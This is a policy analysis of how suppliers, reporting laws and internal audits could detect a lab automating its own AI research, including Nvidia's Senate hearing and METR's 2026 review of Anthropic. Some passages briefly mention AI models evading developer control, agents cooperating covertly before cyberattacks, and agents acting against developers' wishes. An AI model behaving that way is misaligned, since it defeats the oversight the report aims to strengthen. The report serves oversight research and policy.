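| Activity across linked machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Activity inside each machine | How hard the chips and their memory are working | Some providers collect it |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | Normally not |

A cloud provider can use billing records alone to calculate the most computing a client could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues think the provider could probably also use activity records to distinguish large-scale training from inference. Software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy in one set of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. But researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, and real clients' work is more varied.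 Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent client to a regulator.

A provider also has some evidence of whether inference serves customers or the lab itself, because it meters the data entering and leaving a data centre. Chips that serve customers exchange data with the outside world all day, while agents that write code and run experiments for the lab could keep most of their traffic inside the data centre. Growth in inference with little outside traffic would therefore suggest internal use, which satellite images and financial accounts could not show. This would be only a hint, because a lab generating training data or testing a model in bulk would look much the same.

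Each provider also sees only its own part of a lab's computing. Because Anthropic can move work between clouds, its providers would have to compare figures to learn whether its total research use had changed. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that providers share some information, but warns that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

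### What contracts and encryption hide

Under their usual terms, providers don't look at a client's code or data without permission unless they need to keep the machines working or the law compels them. Some also offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps the provider from reading code and data even while the chip is processing them. A lab has good reason to want this because its models are worth stealing.

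Heim and colleagues hope the same technology could help with oversight by letting a lab prove one fact about its work, such as which safety test it had run, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote. The method also needs the lab's cooperation, so it would be more useful to a lab that wanted to prove something than to a suspicious provider.

A provider may know that a client is running twice as many experiments as it was three months ago without knowing whether people or agents designed them, or whether they are producing better models. Someone at the provider might guess, especially after talking to the lab's engineers about what they need next, but a guess is a weak basis for raising the alarm about a major client.

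### How well Nvidia knew where its chips went

A chip maker sees less than a cloud provider, because it often doesn't know where its chips go after the sale. On 3 December 2026 the US Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China despite US export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the rules. *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he blamed a global supply chain with many tiers.

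In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), many of the questions concern Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Some attempts to inspect shipments had failed, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026). So Nvidia could not establish what had happened to the chips it sold to Megaspeed.

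Nvidia could probably have known more. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. In March 2026 its trade association called compulsory tracking "potentially infeasible". Yet Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored a bill to require tracking, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review, which got no response from Nvidia.

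On 30 November, three days before the hearing, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run location software. The software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Two of the eight buildings at Abilene hold about that many.

The timing suggests that Nvidia mainly lacked a reason to look, rather than the technology to do so. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it didn't know, and that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company to find out what officials had told it. Export rules often make a company responsible for what it knows. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge, but officials have to prove it, so a supplier may feel safer with fewer questions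 on file.

Smuggling is harder for a supplier to detect than a lab's research in one way, because smugglers hide the chips, whereas most of a leading American lab's chips are in buildings that their operators know in detail. The hearing is therefore poor evidence of how much Oracle knows about OpenAI's activity at Abilene. It is stronger evidence of how a supplier behaves when it is better off not knowing. Nvidia was slow to look into smuggling even though smuggling is a crime. Speeding up AI research is legal, so a lab's suppliers have even less reason to look into it.

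### What a warning would cost

Several of the largest suppliers depend on the success of the labs they would be reporting:

| Supplier and lab | What the supplier could lose | Why it might speak anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Its shares in OpenAI, and payments that made up close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 | It has supported customer checks in public, and has its own AI models |
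| Oracle and OpenAI | Rent for the chips at Abilene, a site that cost about $31 billion | It needs to know whether OpenAI can keep paying |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Cloud sales and the value of its shares, for which it paid $8 billion by 2025 | It has its own AI models |
| Google and Anthropic | Chip and cloud sales, shares, rent it has guaranteed, and up to $20 billion of further financing | It owns Google DeepMind |
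| SpaceX and Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month under the first contract, and up to $120.5 billion in all | It owns xAI |
| Nvidia and the cloud companies | Repeat orders from a few very large buyers | It could face penalties if chips reach banned users |

A company fears losing a client most when the client can leave easily. If SpaceX reported something its competitors would have kept to themselves, Anthropic could give 90 days' notice and take its business to one of them.

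Amazon and Alphabet could bear such a loss more easily, because Anthropic's whole compute bill is less than a tenth of either company's sales. Their shares in Anthropic may matter more to them than its spending on compute. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion on its first trading day, so each 1 percent was worth $15 billion, about one and a half times what the lab spent on compute in the third quarter. Either company would damage its own investment if its warning led officials to halt Anthropic's research.

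Broadcom and Google have guaranteed some of Anthropic's debt and rent, so they have a strong interest in watching the lab closely. But like its lenders, they are watching for signs that it can't pay, not for signs of rapid self-improvement.

Rivalry seems a better reason for a provider to raise the alarm. If Google saw Anthropic's research suddenly speed up, it might want officials to slow Anthropic down while DeepMind caught up. But the same officials could then ask what DeepMind was doing. Other customers might also stop renting from a provider that had used a customer's records against it, and officials might suspect that the warning was a business tactic. A provider worried about a rival lab might prefer to use what it knew to speed up its own lab's research.

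Concern for its reputation could push a supplier either to raise the alarm or to stay quiet. Silence before a disaster would look terrible afterwards, but a supplier would immediately lose its clients' trust if it raised a false alarm. Huang's experience will have made other executives think harder about their customers. Besides the Senate hearing, he had faced more than 11 hours of closed-door questions from House lawmakers. But senators were angry about chips reaching China, and no cloud company has faced anything similar for helping an American lab work too fast.

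At present, suppliers are not usually required to report what they know about a domestic lab's research, and one that breaks a confidentiality clause to do so risks a lawsuit and the loss of a client.

### Rules for knowing the customer

A know-your-customer rule could change that balance. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require providers to identify any client using more than a set amount of compute. Providers would also check who owned the client, record what the compute was for, and report clients that matched a "high-risk" profile. Microsoft had already called for something similar.

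Some of the warning signs Egan and Heim suggest are close to those someone watching for self-improvement would want. One is a request for much more compute than developers of leading models normally use. Another is a client whose compute use no longer fits its stated purpose, for example because it seems to be training models instead of serving customers. But their proposal concentrates on training and leaves inference for later, so it could miss a lab that began by running more AI workers.

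A fixed threshold would also detect size rather than acceleration. The US government set 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting a training run. One building at Abilene could perform that many operations in about five weeks, at the chip speeds implied by Epoch AI's 2025 estimates. Any leading lab would cross that threshold repeatedly in an ordinary year.

The government adopted only part of the idea and later dropped most of that part. Under an executive order of October 2023, companies had to report very large computing clusters, and the Commerce Department had to make cloud providers report foreign clients who trained very large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that drew on that order and an earlier one about checking foreign clients' identities (Justia, 2024). President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department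 of Commerce)* lists the rule as never enacted.

The department at first replaced it with guidance. In May 2025 the department listed "red flags" for chip sellers and recommended checks on new customers and on cloud companies, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. This still left a large gap, because since 2009 the department had taken the view that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore often rent one in another country.

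A binding rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

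Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, and one building at Abilene has the equivalent of 127,000 H100s. Suppliers must now check a Chinese company that rents a small fraction of one building, but the same checks don't apply to an American lab that fills all eight.

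The rule does show that the government can make suppliers ask difficult questions. It took effect three days after the bureau filed it, and it covers customers that start using chips in a restricted way after the original sale. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A supplier that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is using the chips for, and it would need the same kind of knowledge to warn about self-improvement.

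Congress seems likely to go further in the same direction. Its leaders have agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main one would stop Nvidia selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Officials might learn more from this about where chips go, but little about how an American lab uses its own.

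### Labs that own their computers

Some labs have no outside cloud provider to warn anyone. Google owns its data centres, designs its chips with Broadcom's help, and owns Google DeepMind. The people who can see how many chips DeepMind is using work for the same company. Outside suppliers see only Google's total orders, which needn't change if Google moves chips from its other products to DeepMind. SpaceX likewise owns both xAI and the Colossus data centres.

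Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use of its own chips "internal", and Egan and Heim also suggest that a scheme could cover in-house computing. A law could give Google's cloud division the same duties towards DeepMind as towards Anthropic. The division would have the right records, and its staff might take a legal duty seriously. But they would be reporting on their own employer, so officials would lose the independence that makes an outside supplier's evidence attractive.

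More labs may end up in this position as they get richer. The special-purpose vehicle described in the previous section is buying more than a gigawatt of Google's chips to lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic operates the chips itself, it will have the detailed usage records, and the companies that financed and supplied them may know little more than that the chips are switched on.

### What banks' experience suggests

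Banks also have to choose between a client's business and the public interest, and US law requires them to report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim use banks as their model, but the history they describe is not very encouraging. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

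A penalty of that size would not matter to a cloud company. At $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX would earn $500,000 from Anthropic about every 18 minutes. Even adjusted for inflation since 1985, the penalty would be less than an hour's rent. To have the same effect, a fine would have to be large compared with the contract, or the law would have to put something else at risk, such as the provider's right to sell to the government.

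A bank that can be fined for staying silent but not for reporting too much will report whenever it is in doubt, so more reports don't necessarily mean more useful ones. Complying with financial-crime rules cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. That is almost 180 times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget gave to FinCEN, the Treasury agency that enforces the rules and analyses the reports.

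Cloud providers and chip suppliers would file far fewer reports than banks do. If ten suppliers each reported monthly on each of five labs, officials would receive 600 reports a year, few enough for a small team to read each one carefully. Regulators could also check ten suppliers much more thoroughly than they can check thousands of banks.

In other ways banks have an easier task. A bank that reports a client usually puts only one of its many accounts at risk, and it rarely owns shares in that client. It can see the sender, recipient and amount of a payment, whereas a cloud company can see heavy use of its chips but not the purpose. Banks also look for signs of a crime, whereas Anthropic has told its investors that it wants to automate its research. A supplier that reported it for trying would only repeat what officials could already read in its prospectus.

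When banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some clients split their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported, and Congress made that a crime. Labs already split their work among several clouds for ordinary reasons such as price and supply, so no single provider could treat that as suspicious.

### What would change a supplier's mind

A duty to report would help most if it applied to every supplier. A provider that volunteers information gives its client a reason to leave, but if all providers have to report, the client gains nothing by switching. The duty would also have to cover labs' own data centres, or it would reward labs for leaving the cloud. It would need to cover providers abroad too, which is why Heim and colleagues, as well as Egan and Heim, want other countries to adopt similar rules.

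Suppliers would need protection from lawsuits over what they report. US law gives banks that protection when they report suspicious activity. Without it, a cloud company's lawyers would probably tell the company to honour the confidentiality clause in its contract with the lab. Sending the reports to a government office would also avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the office could add up a lab's use across all its clouds, which the providers can't do among themselves without antitrust risk.

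The trigger for reporting is harder to design. If the limit were twice a lab's current compute, a lab growing fourfold a year would reach it in six months of ordinary business. A law also can't sensibly require a cloud company to decide whether its client is having an intelligence explosion.

Heim and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which clients declare what they use their compute for and providers check this against their own records. Suppose a lab declares that 40 percent of its compute serves customers, but the traffic leaving the data centres fits a figure closer to 20 percent. The provider would only have to report the mismatch, and the lab would have to explain it. The check wouldn't catch a lab that openly declared a large shift towards internal research, because its figures would match, so someone would also have to read the declarations themselves.

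That reader would need to know what is normal. A boom in customers explained the 67 percent rise in Anthropic's compute spending in one quarter of 2026, but an official who had never seen such a jump might have treated it as an emergency. Egan and Heim want the Commerce Department to build this expertise. The department would need engineers who understand how labs use their chips, and the authority to question a lab directly, because the provider usually won't know the answer.

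## What government reporting rules would reveal

A government can require a lab to report how it uses its chips, without going through the lab's suppliers. Several laws already require some form of reporting, but they were written mainly with finished products in mind. The duties tend to apply when a lab trains or releases a very large model, and a lab could speed up its research for months without any unusual training run or release.

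### The rules and where they stand

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first American version of these rules. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. In September 2024 the department proposed a regular quarterly report that would also cover plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never adopted the proposal.

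| Rule and status | What triggers it | What the lab reports | When, and to whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposal of 2024 (revoked; never adopted) | Training a model with over 10^26 FLOP, or having a very large cluster | Training plans, security and test results; size and location of clusters | Quarterly under the proposal, to the Commerce Department | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
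| EU AI Act (the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026) | Training a general-purpose model with over 10^25 FLOP | That the model has reached the threshold, with more detail once it is on the market | Within two weeks, to the European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training a model with over 10^26 FLOP; the main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; serious incidents | Summaries every three months, incidents within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
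| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Much the same, for models with a link to New York | Much the same, plus registration of the company | Summaries every three months, incidents within 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Developing a model with over 10^26 FLOP | Code, training data and the model itself, on request | Before release, to the Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |

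Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal bill in September 2025. It would have the government test advanced models for signs that they could escape human control. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The White House has a separate framework for evaluating the most capable models, but *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House isn't releasing it publicly.

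The EU can impose much larger fines than California. California's maximum is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The EU's maximum depends on the previous year's turnover, so Anthropic could be fined up to about $135 million in 2026. It took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which raises the maximum for 2027 to at least $1 billion. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in Europe. This gives it much more power over a lab than California has, if the Act covers what the lab is doing.

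### What a training threshold leaves out

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips for research. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second and on average achieves 40 percent of that. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that rate they reach 10^26 in about 29 days and perform about 1.3 × 10^27 in a year.

Suppose also that the lab divides this work as OpenAI divided its research spending in 2024, when final training took 9.6 percent. Final training then occupies the chips for 35 days and uses about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just enough to cross the American threshold once. The remaining 1.1 × 10^27 or so operations go to experiments, generated data and research agents. If the lab used all of them for experiments of 10^23 operations each, it could run more than 11,000 experiments in a year, each a thousandth of the size that triggers a report.

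Now suppose that agents take over most of the research, using the same chips. The experiments get better and the next model improves faster. But the final training run can still use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the lab would report the same size as the previous year. That report would cover only a tenth of the year's computing, the part that automation had changed least.

The EU threshold is lower, and these chips would pass it in less than three days. The EU also counts more kinds of computing. Under a recital of the Act (an explanatory paragraph that guides how courts read the law), the total includes computing for all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. The recital's examples are the main stage of training, generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning. Including synthetic data helps, because agents may produce a lot of it. The recital doesn't mention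 experiments on other models, or the inference of an agent that writes the training code. Even if the Commission counted those too, it would learn only a total for each model, and couldn't tell from that how much of the work people had done.

The duty to report clusters, which ended when the 2023 order was revoked, came closer to measuring research capacity. The 100,000 chips in this example have a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second, so they would have been right at the reporting threshold, regardless of the size of the models they trained. An official register would have removed much of the error in estimates based on cooling equipment. But at a site like Abilene, the report would probably have come from Oracle, and officials would still have had to ask what OpenAI was using the chips for.

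### Internal use in California and New York

The two state laws cover a lab's use of its own models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that they do so more explicitly than the EU rules or the federal bill. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. It must review its risk assessments before it uses a new model "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

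The main weakness of California's SB 53 is what it requires labs to put in their quarterly summaries. The summaries cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A lab could assess that risk honestly every quarter without mentioning how fast its research was going. Timing is a smaller problem, because the state would receive about six summaries during the year and a half that Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold speed-up. A lab may, however, propose a different schedule if it is reasonable.

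Whether a lab reports how fast its research is moving depends largely on its own safety policy. The leading labs treat automated research as a danger to watch for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy with a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. With the compute weighting used earlier, four times today's research labour would be enough to double the pace on existing chips. A lab that crossed such a threshold would probably have to discuss it in its next summary. This seems the most likely way for an official to learn of an acceleration under present American law, but it works only as long as the lab keeps that threshold in its policy. A lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, so outsiders would have a chance to notice the change.

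Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff using a model, the hours it runs or how much the lab relies on its work. Labs also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. In one of the paper's examples, a lab assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, although the lab judged each change too small to report. The lab's next quarterly summary should cover this, but the state receives only the summary, not the test results behind it. Neither law provides an independent way to check the summary.

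Incident reports are a poor substitute because they cover failures, such as a model evading its developer's control, and a smooth acceleration wouldn't lead to a report. Whistleblowers might fill part of the gap. California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, but a researcher who noticed that the agents no longer needed help might not qualify. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in New York's law. New York does require large developers to register, so officials know whom to ask.

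The paper's criticism of the federal bill is less convincing for the best-known labs. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and models, but its ban on releasing a model without complying has no force if the lab never releases the model. Kwon and Casper add that officials can't request material from companies they don't know about. That is a real problem with obscure developers, but hardly with Anthropic or OpenAI, which have announced that they are automating their research. Officials could request material from both under such a law. They would have more trouble knowing what to ask for, since a copy of a model doesn't show how many agents are running it or what they have achieved.

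### Whether EU law reaches a model before its release

European regulators already receive what might be the most useful document for an outsider. Labs can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they are following the AI Act, and the code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must send the Commission a detailed report on each of their most advanced models. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that this report must describe how the lab has used the model, including in developing other models, and outline how the lab expects to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

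But the detailed report is due when a lab places the model on the market. Before then, according to Kwon and Casper, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the lab's safety procedures. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR that the models labs use internally are on average about two months ahead of public ones. The gap for GPT-4 was six months. A two-month delay is tolerable at the current pace, but if research were going ten times as fast, labs would make what is now 20 months of progress in that time.

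So a lot depends on whether using a model internally can count as placing it on the market. Pistillo calls the question open, but the argument that it can is stronger than it may sound. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software that lets it do things. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A recital adds that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as being on the market. A research agent is almost certainly a system, because it needs tools, computing and access to the lab's code. The Commission's guidelines also give a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

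However, the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes into service, or to systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that the second exception shouldn't cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models, because that is product research. This seems right for a company that plans to sell the resulting models.

A less prominent exception in the same recital could cause more difficulty. It exempts a company's own model if its use is purely internal, doesn't affect people's rights and is "not essential for providing a product or a service" to anyone outside. A lab could argue that it could still sell its current product without its research agents. The Commission could answer that the agents are building next year's product. That answer gets stronger as the agents do more of the research, so the Act would apply most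 clearly to a lab that had already automated most of it.

The Act's geographic reach is also uncertain. The Act covers people who use an AI system in the EU, even if its developer is elsewhere, and it can cover a system abroad if its output is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign lab that runs research agents outside Europe and shares their results with its European staff. The case for coverage is weaker for an American lab whose agents and researchers are all in the United States, and nobody yet knows how courts would interpret "in the Union".

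If the Act does apply, the code requires a lab to update its report when a model's capabilities change materially, a trigger that the American rules lack. The code's examples include access to more tools and an increase in inference compute, which are fairly close to what an accelerating lab would be doing. However, the lab still judges which changes are material.

### What regulators could ask for instead

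None of these rules requires a lab to report how much of its research is done by AI. In their September paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports on this, along with the pace of progress and the procedures for overseeing research agents. They would also apply the strictest requirements to labs whose systems are best at AI research, rather than to any lab that trains a large enough model.

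Chan, Padarath and colleagues, an overlapping group, had already worked out 14 possible indicators in March. These seven bear most directly on whether a lab is accelerating:

| Indicator | Change that would suggest automation | Other possible cause | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of compute | More inference for the lab itself, relative to customers | Cheaper inference, or a change in the market | High |
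| Compute as a share of R&D spending | A rising share | A larger training run, or dearer chips | Moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI | New company priorities | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers | A fall | Funding or the job market | Moderate to high |
| What AI may do without approval | Permission to launch large training runs | Written rules that differ from practice | Moderate to high |
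| AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt its recommendations almost unchanged | Staff misjudge its influence | High |
| Compute needed for a given performance | A faster fall | Better data, or larger training runs | Low to moderate |

Some of these are less informative than they look. The number of researchers could rise during automation, because people become more valuable as long as the work still needs them for something. Compute's share of spending has a different problem, which Anthropic's accounts illustrate. The formula is

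share = R&D compute cost ÷ total R&D spending × 100

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute, of which $2.4 billion went on serving customers, leaving about $6.5 billion for research. If its whole research budget was $9.7 billion, compute took about 67 percent. If research compute grows fourfold over the next year and other research costs double, compute's share of the research budget rises to 80 percent without anything unusual happening. If research compute grows eightfold instead, the share reaches 89 percent. Twice as much research compute thus raises this indicator by only nine points, on top of a 13-point rise that would have happened anyway.

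How a lab divides its compute is a much better signal. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, of which 40 serve customers and 3 run agents for its own researchers. If the business simply grows fourfold, those become 160 and 12, and the ratio stays the same. If the lab instead moves chips from other research until its agents use 24 units, the ratio becomes eight times as large without the lab buying any chips. This change wouldn't show up in satellite images, accounts or orders. A regulator would still need to know the normal trend, because OpenAI's researchers were recently doubling their spending on coding agents about every month.

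A law could also base its reporting trigger on inference. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on cumulative inference compute, since officials could verify it more easily than a lab's description of what its systems do. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, agents would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations if they used 3 percent of the year's computing, and about 3 × 10^26 if they used 24 percent. A limit of 10^26 on internal inference would therefore reveal the change that did not appear in the training report. But a lab with a million such chips would exceed that limit with less than 1 percent of its computing, so a fixed number would go out of date quickly, as the training thresholds have. A limit on the ratio of internal to customer inference would last longer.

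Better figures would also help settle the economic argument about whether compute holds research back. Chan and colleagues want labs to report how they split R&D spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. An actual yearly figure for research compute would replace the guess Whitfill and Wu had to make.

The *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, discusses the evidence that would help governments and the public keep track of automated research. It notes that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It is worth asking labs about these tasks specifically, because the indicators might barely move when AI takes over one remaining human task, but progress could speed up sharply if that task had been holding everything else back. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give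 high-level research direction as an example of such a task.

### Cost, secrets and the use of the reports

Compute use and research spending are the easiest indicators to report and among the most useful. Labs already track their compute closely because it is so expensive, and they already keep accounts of research spending. They would need a common way to label each computing job, so that two labs don't report the same kind of work as "experiment" and "training". Other indicators would be harder to report. Tracking how researchers spend their time needs new software that monitors their screens, which they may resent, and tracing defects in AI-written work means recording which parts AI wrote. A badly written rule could also burden ordinary research, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge, because testing a system is hard to distinguish from relying on it.

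Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. A rival that knew how a lab divided its compute could learn a lot about its strategy, and in 2024 many labs stopped publishing even the size of their main training runs. The usual answer is confidential reporting, and Kwon and Casper point to banking, nuclear power and medicines, where regulators already handle valuable secrets. It would require staff who understood the material and secure offices, which would also interest foreign intelligence services.

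Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments might collect some figures only as industry-wide totals. This would protect secrets but obscure a jump at any one lab. If five equally large labs each use 5 percent of their compute for internal agents and one of them jumps to 25 percent, the average rises to 9 percent. An official who saw only the average couldn't tell whether one lab had increased its share sharply or all five had increased theirs slightly. To spot a single self-improving lab, at least the regulator must know which company each figure comes from.

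A lab might also understate its automation because it feared government intervention. Independent staff surveys, standard methods of measurement and the outside evidence described in earlier sections would make this harder. The total compute a lab reports should match its contracts, its suppliers' billing records and the capacity of its data centres. How the lab divides that total among different uses is harder to confirm, although cloud providers can roughly check it against customer traffic. Resource use is probably more useful for checking a lab's report than as a warning by itself, because it can reveal a false total even when it can't show what the compute was used for.

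Officials could have accurate figures and still not know when to act. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that the proposed indicators mostly lag behind events and that nobody has said what value would be too high. Anthropic and OpenAI publish similar figures but don't specify a level at which they would slow down. The paper instead proposes a kind of oral exam, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can.

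This test is useful because failing it has a clear consequence, and staff would presumably start to fail if agents produced research faster than people could follow it. It would be a weaker measure of speed, since a slow lab could fail because its staff were careless, and a fast one could pass if its researchers understood the few projects the auditor happened to choose. It would work better alongside the figures on compute than in place of them.

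The government could also misuse the information. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed system could let it hold back every lab except a favourite. A duty to report doesn't by itself give officials the power to stop anyone, and sending the same figures to independent auditors would make selective treatment easier to notice. Publishing the evaluation criteria would also help, so a framework that the White House keeps to itself is a concern. A government that learned that a domestic lab was pulling ahead might also see a military advantage and encourage the lab instead of restraining it.

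Other countries would not see a confidential report to Washington, and the report would not cover labs in China. The think tank IFP therefore recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways to verify what each side's labs are doing, and that countries with national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for this.

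## Inside measurement as a check: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic in 2026 is the best example so far of a lab whose research sped up, so it can help test whether chips and accounts would reveal an acceleration. METR measured the company's progress from inside, and outsiders can compare METR's result with what they could see at the time.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR didn't ask to try those models itself and that Anthropic could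 turn down individual requests.

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

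So even someone with every internal benchmark score could barely rule out that nothing had changed. Most of the METR team still settled on a figure of about two for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They also relied on other evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered. The list includes measurements from each stage of training, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

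METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes mattered substantially in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

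Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed METR's key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said this information could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The missing evidence might not have resolved the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

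Labs had been more open with METR about whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Labs have a stronger commercial reason to withhold evidence about research speed, because it is more useful to rivals than evidence about this risk.

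### Who bought the extra experiments

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A regulator who watched only the size of training runs, which most reporting thresholds measure, would therefore have missed the cause. METR also foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, although the supporting analysis is redacted.

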